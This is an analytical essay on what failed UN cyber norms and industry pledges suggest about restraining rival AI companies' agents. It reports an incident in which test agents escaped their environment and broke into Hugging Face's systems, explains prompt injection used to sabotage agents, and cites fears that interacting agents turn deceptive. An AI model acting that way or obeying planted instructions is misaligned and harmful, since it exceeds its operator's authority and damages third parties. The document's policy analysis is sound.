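# What failed cyber norms predict about binding the AI agents of rival companies

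## What a cyber norm is, and how one company's agents can harm a rival

A cyber norm is a shared expectation about what states or companies may do to other people's computer systems. Governments have been trying to agree on such norms since 1998, and the best-known result is a United Nations list of eleven voluntary norms for states. Every member state endorsed the list, but Global Partners Digital (2019) pointed out that it achieves nothing unless states put it into practice.

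AI companies now face a version of the same problem. They run agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using software, accounts and networks. OpenAI disclosed that, in July 2026, agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other companies have accused rivals of copying their models' abilities or of sending agents where they were not welcome. Can any rule bind companies whose agents act against one another, given how little the cyber norms restrained states?

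Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, describes how an agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. The operator is the company that runs the agent and could stop it. An operator can govern every agent inside its own organization, but rivals' agents meet in marketplaces that several companies share under agreed rules, or on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents in these settings, and that no single company's controls can reach those failures.

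### Norms, laws, contracts and pledges

Political scientists define a norm as a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind should behave. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, divide the definition into four parts: a group the norm applies to, a behaviour it requires or forbids, a reason for regarding that behaviour as proper or improper, and a common expectation within the group. In a possible norm that AI developers do not let their agents log in with stolen passwords, the developers are the group, the logging in is the behaviour, and criminal law or professional ethics supplies the reason. The common expectation is the hard part, because no developer can create it alone. The United States condemned hacking for commercial gain for years without creating a norm against it, as Martha Finnemore wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2017. One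 began to form only when China, Britain and other large economies signed on. Even then, members of a group may endorse a norm without changing their behaviour.

A law is a rule that a state makes and enforces. Laws and norms overlap, since legislators often pass a law to create an expectation, and professional habits sometimes become statutes. A contract is an agreement between particular parties that they can enforce in court, such as the terms of service a customer accepts when opening an account. A pledge is a public promise that nobody else has the right to enforce. It may help a norm to form, but a company that drops a pledge owes nobody damages.

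Whichever of these labels a rule carries, it binds a company when breaking it brings a penalty the company cannot refuse. Such a penalty can come from a court, a regulator, a contract partner or a gatekeeper, meaning a company or body that controls access others need and can withdraw it from rule-breakers. An app store's private policy may therefore bind a software company tightly, while a treaty may hardly bind a state at all. Finnemore's example of such a state is Saudi Arabia, which is a party to the convention on discrimination against women.

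The terms of use that AI companies attach to their models are a doubtful case. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that developers had suspended some accounts for breaches but that none had sought damages or a court order. They thought the developers had good reason to hold back, because copyright mostly does not cover a model's outputs or its weights (the numbers it learns in training), which makes it unclear what the developer is licensing. Clauses that restrict competition are also probably harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use. A breach of contract is not automatically a crime, as Karim (2026) explains in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, and a contract helps the developer only if the developer can detect the breach, trace it and put a figure on the loss.

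A rule produces restraint when it stops an actor from committing a harmful act that the actor would otherwise have committed. A company that never meant to attack anyone shows no restraint by signing a ban on attacks. Penalties do not always produce restraint either, since a company may willingly pay a $1 million fine for an advantage worth $50 million. Counting signatures or fines is therefore a poor way to find out whether a rule works.

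### Attribution, dual-use ambiguity and defection

Three difficulties recur in disputes over hacking, and all of them have homely equivalents.

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an act, well enough to justify a response. Suppose a driver dents a parked van and leaves, and a camera records the number plate. The plate identifies the car, but not who was driving or whether an employer had sent the driver on a delivery with an impossible schedule. Online, the identifying evidence may also be false. Finnemore and Hollis describe attackers who disguise their work as someone else's. They also describe governments that act through private hackers, so even a correct technical trace may not establish who is responsible.

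Dual-use ambiguity is the difficulty of telling a forbidden act from a permitted one when both use the same tools and leave the same traces. A man picking the lock on a front door may be a burglar or a locksmith the tenant called. A passer-by cannot tell which, because the picks and the scratches on the lock are the same in both cases and he cannot see whether the man has permission.

Defection means breaking a rule for one's own gain while others keep it. For example, two bakers in a village might agree to close on Sundays so that both can rest. Each would earn more by opening while the other stays closed, and each knows the other has noticed this. If one opens, the other has little reason to stay closed, so the agreement can collapse even though both liked it.

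### Five kinds of conduct

An agent can harm a rival company by breaking into its systems, sabotaging its agents, or deceiving them when they deal with each other. It can also extract outputs from the rival's model or use the rival's platform against the rival's wishes. The legality of these acts varies a good deal, sometimes even between acts of the same kind.

Intrusion is the clearest case. A company that enters a rival's private systems without permission, by exploiting a flaw or using someone else's password, commits a crime almost everywhere; Finnemore and Hollis cite statutes in the United States, Britain, China, Germany and India. This also applies to systems that are partly public. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

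Sabotage means making a rival's agent fail, leak information or act against its operator. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, expect attackers to use it to extract sensitive information, and to exploit the links between agents to spread viruses. Breaking into the machine that runs an agent is clearly intrusion. But a shop could hide text on its own website that falsely tells visiting agents a competitor's product is unsafe, without entering anyone's computer or making the agents visit. Computer-crime law fits this case badly, though the false claim may well be unlawful on other grounds. A shop that simply blocks visiting agents is, in most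 circumstances, only controlling access to its own site.

Extraction is more contested. It involves distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil each other's models too. The dispute is over distillation that is large-scale and disguised. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the accusation to six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique but condemns campaigns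 that run through a grey market of intermediaries and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that distillation is not theft. The distiller never obtains the model's weights or code. Copyright does not protect text without a human author, and trade secrecy is hard to claim for answers that any customer can buy. Distillers often break the terms of service, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), an ordinary breach of terms is generally not an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Using false accounts or borrowed credentials to get round a cut-off might be an offence. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, likewise holds that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller gained access and under what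 limits. Sokhansanj also suggests that DeepSeek's share of the exchanges Anthropic counted, only about 150,000, may be closer to what every AI company does.

*The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) points out that eight days before the agencies' warning, the US Justice Department had argued in court that AI companies may train on other people's copyrighted writing without a licence. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because using a false account is different from training on a published newspaper article. But together they make it harder to persuade a Chinese developer that the rule rests on principle.

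One company has already sued a competitor over an AI agent that used its platform against its wishes. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers an assistant that shops on Amazon at a user's request. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued. In March 2026, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a district judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and ordered it to keep its agents off Amazon's systems. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising.

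The appeals court threw out the order in August. The judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to criminal charges. In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon still has other options. The judges ruled only on access under the hacking statutes, did not address tort claims, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalled that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. He suggested that an AI company may yet be held responsible if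 it does enough to assist its users.

Deception between agents is the kind of harm with the least case law. A company's purchasing agent might invent a competing offer, or a selling agent might misstate what a product can do. Human negotiators can hide their highest price without breaking any rule, but a seller who lies about an important fact to win a contract may be liable for fraud or misrepresentation. Agents introduce a new situation, in which a program writes the false statement and no employee approves it. SIPRI's researchers fear that agents interacting in large numbers could become deceptive or coercive because such behaviour gets results. They noted in 2025 that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test their agents against one another's.

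### What the operator meant

A company can bear very different degrees of responsibility for the same damage. Suppose a travel company's agent knocks a rival's booking site offline. The rival sees the same outage in each of three cases. The company may have ordered it. It may have taken a careless risk by telling the agent to collect every fare on the site by morning, setting no limit on traffic and checking nothing. Or it may have set a sensible limit, but the agent's requests triggered a fault that nobody knew about, so the company neither intended nor foresaw the harm.

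If a rule punishes only deliberate attacks, careless companies go unpunished, and every company has a reason to avoid learning too much about what its agents are doing. Punishing all harm equally would also penalize companies that had been careful. People can also dispute whether harm resulted from carelessness or bad luck. OpenAI calls its agents' actions against Hugging Face unintended, but it had disabled certain safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do.

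States make a similar excuse when they blame an attack on individuals. After intruders stole records from the US government's personnel office, China arrested several people it described as the hackers, but American officials reportedly doubted that individuals had acted alone. A company can likewise blame its agent, but its excuse will sometimes be true.

### How companies differ from states

It is tempting to assume that companies must be easier to bind than states. Four differences point that way, and each needs testing.

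A court can order one American company to pay another, but that does not help much when the other company is in Shanghai. Customers might leave a supplier that attacks its competitors, though they might equally welcome the cheaper product that results. AI companies also have contracts with cloud providers, marketplaces and often each other, so a partner may be able to cut off a company that breaks the rules. But the 24,000 accounts suggest how a determined company could come back under other names.

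The last difference is that a company has more control over its agent than most governments have over the hackers who work for them. The company trains the agent or chooses the model, writes its instructions and can shut it off. But this control is partial. The same instruction does not always produce the same action, and SIPRI's researchers stress how hard it is to predict the steps an agent will choose. A company could therefore sign a rule in good faith and break it by accident.

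Anyone who proposes a rule for these companies must therefore answer five questions. Could an outsider tell the forbidden act from ordinary use? Can someone trace the act to the company responsible? Is a company better off keeping the rule, even when a rival may be breaking it? Will its agents obey the rule? Who enforces it?

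## What governments and companies tried, and how much restraint followed

Russia raised hacking at the United Nations in 1998, when it submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, noting that new technologies could threaten the security of states and inviting members to say whether international principles on the subject would be worth having. Henriksen (2019) explains in *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* that Russia chose that committee because it worried about an arms race against a stronger United States and wanted an agreement modelled on arms control. The United States did not want new legal limits on its own capabilities, and took its resolutions about hacking to the committees on economic and social affairs. This disagreement helps explain much of what happened at the UN afterwards.

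Six Groups of Governmental Experts did most of the drafting. These were panels of officials from fifteen to twenty-five countries, and they could issue a report only if every member agreed. The first group began in 2004 and produced nothing, which RUSI's *UN Norms*, a commentary from a British defence institute, attributes to American opposition. By the time a second group met in 2009, attackers had disrupted Estonia's banks and government websites, and Russia had combined hacking with its war in Georgia. That group agreed on a short report in 2010. In 2013 a later group agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what states do with computers.

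### The eleven norms

Experts from twenty states, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and Israel, agreed on the list of eleven norms in June 2015. That December the UN General Assembly called on all its members to follow it. Most of the norms are about cooperation between states, such as sharing information or answering requests for help. Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, counts only three that prohibit anything, and thinks the list reads like "perfunctory, self-evident truths".

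Under the best-known norm, a state should not use hacking to damage or impair critical infrastructure, the systems that supply the public with services such as electricity, water and hospital care. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) expanded on the list six years later and gave examples ranging from power generation to elections, but it let each state decide what counts as critical.

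Another norm protects emergency response teams, the specialists who contain an attack and get systems running again. States should not harm these teams' systems or use the teams to attack anyone else. Armies have a similar understanding that they should not shoot at ambulances or hide soldiers in them.

Two more norms concern the products that people buy. Under the first, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain and try to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions, so that a software update doesn't install anything else along with it. Under the second, states should encourage anyone who finds a security flaw to report it, so that the maker can fix it before an attacker exploits it.

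Two qualifications weaken the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The norms are voluntary, and they do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. The infrastructure norm repeats the second qualification, since it bars a state only from activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". A victim who invokes this norm must therefore show that the attack was illegal, and the experts left much of that question for further study.

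The experts also left out the conduct that worried governments most. According to RUSI, UN negotiators routinely exclude espionage and discussed offensive operations only in general terms, while cybercrime belonged to a different UN office. No major power would give up offensive hacking, so leaving it out made agreement possible. AI companies could likewise agree quickly on a code of conduct that does not mention distillation.

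### The breakdown of 2017

A fifth group of experts was asked to say how international law applies to hacking, but in June 2017 it ended its work without agreement. Cuba rejected the draft, and apparently China and Russia did too. The official objection was that the draft named three legal doctrines. Self-defence allows a state to answer an armed attack with force. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop. International humanitarian law governs how armies fight once a conflict has begun, and forbids them to target civilians.

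Cuba's representative argued that naming these doctrines would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. States "claiming to be victims" of hacking could then impose sanctions or even use force, Cuba said, and the strongest states would benefit most. The American representative replied that governments unwilling to affirm the rules evidently believed they could do whatever they liked online.

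Henriksen finds Cuba's legal objection hard to accept, because the 2015 experts had already agreed that the entire Charter applies, and the Charter includes the right of self-defence. Henriksen suggests instead that governments may hold back for strategic reasons, either to see where the technology is going before they commit themselves or because they find vague law convenient. China's position seemed to reflect some of this. Still, the fear of militarization had some basis, since many states had placed their hackers under military command.

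The experts could list things that states should not do, but they could not agree on how a victim may respond or who decides that a violation has occurred. Companies negotiating a rule about agents should expect the same trouble. Most would sign a clause against breaking into a rival's systems, but far fewer would sign one that lets a competitor cut off their access based on an accusation.

### Two tracks, then a permanent forum

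In 2018 the General Assembly responded to the failure by setting up both a working group open to every member state, which Russia had proposed, and another panel of experts, which the United States had proposed. The duplication did less damage than it might have, because both bodies produced agreed reports in 2021. The experts added several paragraphs of guidance to each norm. They recommended, for instance, that a government review and oversee any operation that might affect another country's infrastructure, though outsiders cannot check whether it has done so.

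A second working group ran from 2021 to July 2025. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) draws on 3,210 statements that states delivered over the group's eleven sessions, along with 912 written statements and 198 working papers. When the group ended, the list still had eleven norms. RUSI mentions two proposed additions, one about access to technology and one about countermeasures, and the group adopted neither. Some states wanted all states to carry out the existing norms, while others wanted new norms or a treaty.

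In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states accommodated both camps by agreeing that they could develop new norms and implement existing ones in parallel. They left the proposals for new norms to the group's successor, along with an unfinished checklist of practical steps for following the existing norms. Like the norms, the checklist is voluntary, and RUSI complains that it sets a low baseline, with items such as acknowledging receipt of a message.

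The group did create a working directory of officials whom governments can contact during an incident. Dominioni and Persi Paoli regard such confidence-building measures as among the areas of most concrete progress. RUSI is less impressed, because most countries in these exchanges were never likely to attack one another, and the few that might do so have no channel of their own.

Since 2026 these talks have had a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. It holds a plenary every year, two smaller thematic groups meet between plenaries, and a conference reviews how it works in the fifth year. Decisions need consensus, so any state can block one. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the old dispute over a treaty has moved into the new forum. Delegates used to have to settle on a text before their mandate ran out, but they no longer have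 that deadline.

The Mechanism had a slow start. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that the opening meeting in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would run the thematic groups. At the first full plenary in July, delegates adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, and the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, confirmed Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands as facilitators. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who argued that all member states should have chosen them. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) adds that Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the thematic groups' first meetings for 7–11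 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the Mechanism's work on substance.

Companies have little say in the Mechanism. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to attend. A single objection was enough, and no reason was required. EU Cyber Direct notes that many of the excluded applicants run networks or study attacks for a living. The norms also don't mention AI. In July several delegations said that AI speeds up attacks and lets less skilled people carry them out, but UNIDIR also records requests that the Mechanism avoid repeating discussions of AI governance elsewhere in the UN. López co-chairs one of those discussions, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which might help. For now, companies have no reason to expect this forum to produce a rule that protects them from rivals' agents.

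### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on its members to follow the norms, intruders took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened the circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power, some for up to six hours. The intruders had entered the companies' networks months earlier through infected email attachments. During the blackout they flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers could not get through to report it.

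This was a very clear case for the infrastructure norm. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, but other governments took years to impose a penalty. In July 2020, the European Union sanctioned the Russian military intelligence unit it held responsible, and the United States charged six of the unit's officers that October. By then, the same unit had also cut off power to part of Kyiv, in December 2016.

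### NotPetya

The expert group collapsed in June 2017, and NotPetya struck on the 27th. The attackers had planted a hidden function in updates for M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. It spread by itself between networks and soon reached the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion.

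NotPetya disrupted Ukrainian banks and transport, so the infrastructure norm was relevant again, and the supply-chain norm covers tampering like the poisoned update. The norm on reporting flaws also applies, which is awkward for the United States. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had built around a flaw in Windows. The agency kept the flaw secret for years, until somebody leaked the tool. This did not clearly break the norm, under which states should encourage reporting but are not expressly required to disclose every flaw they find.

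In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. American sanctions followed in March, and European sanctions and American charges in 2020 also covered the attack. This response was much quicker than the response to the blackout. Britain accused Russia of disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty and the United States called the attack reckless, but neither cited the eleven norms in its statement. Russia denied responsibility and was never likely to hand over its officers.

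### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that the United States and its allies link to the Chinese state. In February 2024, US agencies reported finding the group in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, some of which it had been inside for at least five years. The networks held little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that the group was positioning itself to disrupt these services in a major crisis or a war.

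The US government published warnings and technical advice, and the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the group's malware from hundreds of American routers that the group had been using to hide its activity. China denied involvement. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had made remarks that the Americans present took as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan.

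It is doubtful whether Volt Typhoon has broken the infrastructure norm, which forbids a state to damage infrastructure or impair its use. Nobody has shown that the group did either. RUSI suggests closing this gap with a new norm against placing malware on another state's infrastructure in peacetime for later use. But inside its victims' networks Volt Typhoon relied mainly on administrative tools that were already there, so a norm about malware would miss much of what it did. A company rule that forbids harm to a rival's systems would have the same gap as the infrastructure norm, because an agent could enter those systems and keep its access for later without harming them.

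### How victims explained their responses

In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), the lawyers Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined a wider set of eleven cyber operations to see whether governments had behaved as though they accepted the rules in the Tallinn Manual. The Manual sets out how a group of mostly Western scholars, invited by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, thought international law applies to hacking. The operations included the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of emails from the US Democratic Party, and NotPetya.

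In another case, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, and one of them got into the control system of a small dam in New York State. The US government quietly asked other countries to help block the traffic. In 2016 it charged seven Iranians with computer crimes. Officials talked about sabotage and promised to change the behaviour of governments that did such things, but they did not say which rule of international law Iran had broken.

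Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Manual's rules, and that governments differed in how much they wanted the law to be clear. They also found that victims often preferred silence or ambiguity to a legal claim. They did think that the need to respond together might eventually make states more interested in common rules. Their study is only indirect evidence about the eleven norms, because it tested acceptance of a separate text, a scholarly reading of the law. Still, governments do little to strengthen any of these rules when they won't say which one someone broke.

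Some governments have since become more specific. After hackers disabled Albanian government services in July 2022, Albania blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations. The White House said Iran had disregarded the norm on infrastructure, and the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry. This was much closer to a working rule, because governments named the norm and imposed penalties within about two months. But within days of breaking off relations, Albania reported another attack, on its border police's computers, and blamed the same attackers.

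### What the companies promised

Technology companies had reason to want limits, since they owned many of the systems governments were attacking. In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a Digital Geneva Convention. Under the proposal, governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and would report flaws to the manufacturer instead of hoarding them. An independent organization, which Smith compared to the agency that inspects nuclear sites, would investigate attacks and publish evidence about who was behind them. Governments did not take up the treaty.

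In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies, including Facebook, Cisco, Oracle and SAP, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect their customers everywhere and not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises". The original signatories did not include Google, Apple, Amazon or any company from China or Russia. The accord later grew to more than 150 signatories. It does not define "innocent", so a company that builds tools for its own country's military could probably sign it in good faith.

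Siemens had launched the Charter of Trust two months earlier at the Munich Security Conference, with a small group of mostly European partners such as Airbus, Allianz and Deutsche Telekom. IBM joined them, but Microsoft and the big internet companies did not. The charter's ten principles concern the members' own security, including commitments to build protection into products and oversee suppliers. In 2019 Siemens began writing minimum security requirements into its new supplier contracts, and a supplier that ignored them could lose the business. Of everything the companies produced in these two years, these requirements came closest to a binding rule, and they relied on the buying power of one customer.

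President Emmanuel Macron of France presented the broader Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, with the support of more than fifty states and hundreds of companies and other organizations. Two of its nine principles come close to addressing the conduct of AI companies. Supporters commit to preventing the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage, and to stopping private parties from "hacking back" (breaking into an attacker's systems to retaliate or recover stolen data). The United States did not join until 2021, and Russia and China have never joined.

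There is no public record of the Tech Accord, the Charter of Trust or the Paris Call expelling or penalizing a member for breaking its commitments. Every member may have kept its promises, but it is hard to see how anyone would have discovered a violation, because none of the three agreements gave an outside body the power to investigate and punish members. The drafters mostly imagined companies as victims of hacking or suppliers of secure products, and gave little thought to one signatory attacking another, which is now the situation that matters.

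### Acts that nobody committed

Devanny argues that norms "don't get anyone very far." Cybercrime has grown since 2015, and the planting of access in other countries' infrastructure appears to have got worse. Governments have kept breaking the norms with little more to fear than embarrassment. Devanny attributes part of the trouble to divisions inside governments, where diplomats negotiate a text while their colleagues in the military and the intelligence services protect their freedom to operate, or carry on as before. A company could easily have the same problem if its policy team signs a code of conduct that the engineers running its agents have never read.

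This is strong evidence that the norms did not stop hacking, but weaker evidence that they produced no restraint, because an abandoned operation leaves no victim and usually no public document. The number of known attacks is also a poor measure of restraint, since it rises when more countries learn to hack and when defenders get better at noticing attacks. Attacks on power grids could have increased since 2015 and still be rarer than they would have been without the norm.

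Even when a case of restraint comes to light, the reason may have nothing to do with a norm. The *New York Times* reported in 2009 that, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners had prepared to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by hacking. Officials held back because they feared the damage would spread through the world's banking system. They made that decision twelve years before the eleven norms existed. If they had made it in 2016, somebody would probably have counted it as a success for the norms.

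Two groups of scholars think that people who call cyber norms a failure overlook how limits develop. Finnemore and Hollis treat norms as slow processes in which people argue over what a norm means, break it, get criticized and adjust. Signing a text is only one step in the process. In 2011 Finnemore compared the work to managing a chronic illness, which nobody expects to cure quickly.

The cases give this theory some support. Russia and China denied responsibility rather than claiming a right to do what they were accused of. The White House did not mention the norms in its 2018 statement on NotPetya, but it cited one against Iran in 2022. States have also repeatedly reaffirmed the list, even in some very bad years for diplomacy. But denial is easy, and governments denied their covert operations long before 2015. The theory is also of little practical use unless its supporters say what would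 count as failure. If a norm can survive any number of violations because the process is still going on, a company cannot tell whether to rely on it.

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American strategists, put more weight on how states behave than on written rules. In 2018 they argued that states were already competing within tacit limits. Governments hack one another constantly but stay below the level that would count as an armed attack, and each learns what the others will tolerate from how they react. Fischerkeller and Harknett were also defending an American policy of continuously confronting hostile hackers, which they hoped would help build such limits.

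The three operations partly fit this picture. None of the victims responded with military force, and Henriksen wrote in November 2018 that no cyberattack had yet killed or injured anyone. Volt Typhoon's operators may have held back because of a tacit limit, or they may have been saving their access for a war. NotPetya fits least well, because a limit that allows $10 billion of damage gives companies little protection. Nobody died, but it is unclear whether the attackers were observing any limit, because they could not control their program, which spread far outside Ukraine and even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft.

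AI companies would have difficulty reproducing even this modest restraint. Governments learned one another's limits over decades of hacking one another, and they had a strong reason to be careful because a mistake might lead to war. A company whose agent goes too far is more likely to face a lawsuit. Tacit limits also depend on each side being able to assume that the other's conduct is deliberate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had not intended them to, so Hugging Face could learn what the agents were capable of but not what OpenAI was willing to do.

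## Writing a rule that separates attack from ordinary use

A rule against hacking has to describe the conduct it forbids. Governments found this difficult because attackers, spies and security staff all look for weak points in a network, run commands from an administrator's account and copy files.

### Why an intruder's purpose is hard to read

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argues that even a government with purely defensive aims has reasons to break into other countries' networks. Reading a hostile hacking unit's files is often the best way to learn what it is planning. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence officers had hacked the Russian group Cozy Bear and used what they saw to warn the United States about an intrusion at the State Department. Governments also break in early because finding a way into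 a well-guarded network may take months, so a state that wants the option of disrupting an enemy in wartime has to prepare in peacetime.

The government that discovers the intruder cannot see these motives. Access that lets someone read files will often let them delete the files later. A cautious government assumes the worst and breaks into the other side's networks in return, which the other side finds equally alarming. Buchanan adapts this idea from the study of war, where it is called the security dilemma: two states that only want to be safe end up frightening each other.

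American agencies could infer Volt Typhoon's purpose from its choice of victims. Its purpose would have been much harder to infer if it had broken into a foreign ministry, which holds plenty of information worth stealing.

States have also never agreed to give up espionage. After Chinese hackers took the personnel records of millions of US government employees, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said American spies would not have hesitated to do the same. The UN norms mostly don't address spying, so a state whose hackers are found in a network can let others assume they were only spying. The United States did object to spying that benefits a country's companies, but that distinction depends on who reads the stolen files afterwards, which the victim's network doesn't record.

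This rule is easier to write for companies than for states, because no court recognizes a company's right to spy inside a competitor's private systems. A company that breaks in cannot excuse itself by saying it only took information, so a drafter can forbid the entry whatever its purpose.

### How a control on spyware caught the people who fight it

Governments once tried to write a hacking rule in technical terms. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union, that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Sellers need a government licence to export a controlled product. In 2013, after the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to watch dissidents, Britain and France persuaded the group to add "intrusion software" to its lists.

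Experts involved in the negotiations told the legal site Just Security that the drafters were targeting commercial surveillance products such as FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police agencies. The drafters meant to exclude exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, because researchers need them for legitimate work.

According to Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018), the definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract data, or change the normal course of a program so that it would run instructions from outside. The drafters tried to protect researchers by not controlling intrusion software itself. They controlled the products that operate or communicate with it, and the technology for developing it.

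This did not protect researchers. Ordinary security products also change how other programs run, to watch for malware. Researchers usually prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit for it, so a researcher who explained an exploit to a colleague abroad could be exporting technology for developing intrusion software.

The problem became obvious in 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the control. Companies would need licences to export commercial penetration-testing products, which customers use to attack their own systems to find weak points. They might also need a licence for any exploit they sent abroad or gave to a foreign national. The proposal contained no exception for research. According to Learn Export Compliance, a site about trade rules, commenters gave regulators the example of researchers who find a flaw in a foreign company's software and cannot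 act on it at once. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American negotiators, called the original aim "noble" in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar 'cyberweapons' agreement under Trump*, but said that defenders would not be able to exchange information they needed to analyse flaws and malware.

The department withdrew the proposal. American negotiators failed to get narrower wording from the other members in December 2016 but succeeded a year later. The 2017 text covers software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, while the old text covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with such software. The new text exempts updates that a system's owner or operator has authorized, and technology that people share to report a flaw or respond to an incident. A contributor to The Hill thought the security industry could now "breathe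 easier". Hinck was less sure, because the broad definition of intrusion software remained and might still cover legitimate tools with other purposes.

The United States did not put its own version into effect until 2022. That rule has a wide exception for security products, but an exporter loses it if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without permission from the system's owner or operator. Governments had taken more than eight years to move from describing what the software does to asking whether the computer's owner had agreed. Anyone writing a rule for AI agents can start with that question.

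### Where agents fall on two scales

A better draft in 2013 would have avoided some of this trouble, but the technology itself may have caused part of it. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe rate 24 military technologies on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

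The parties to an agreement need close inspections to catch cheating when a technology has low distinguishability. High integration makes those inspections risky, because inspectors see much more than they came to check. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both properties in a "dead zone," where an agreement needs intrusive inspections that are too risky for any party to accept.

Battleships were easy to tell from cargo ships by their guns and armour, so the naval powers could limit them in 1922 without inspectors. Nuclear technology is harder to judge, since a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. But nuclear plants are isolated from most other industry, and states have let inspectors into them for decades. Space weapons became harder to separate from ordinary spacecraft. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair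 it could also wreck it, and armies and businesses were coming to depend on satellites for many other things. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times.

Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in the dead zone, with drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and later space technology. Of these five, only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no standing system of inspection. Five technologies are a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe rated them knowing how the negotiations had ended. According to War on the Rocks, a defence publication, the talks on inspections for the convention also failed partly because of ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls and commercial confidentiality. The confidentiality disputes are fairly good evidence for the theory, though, because companies were worried about what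 inspectors would see.

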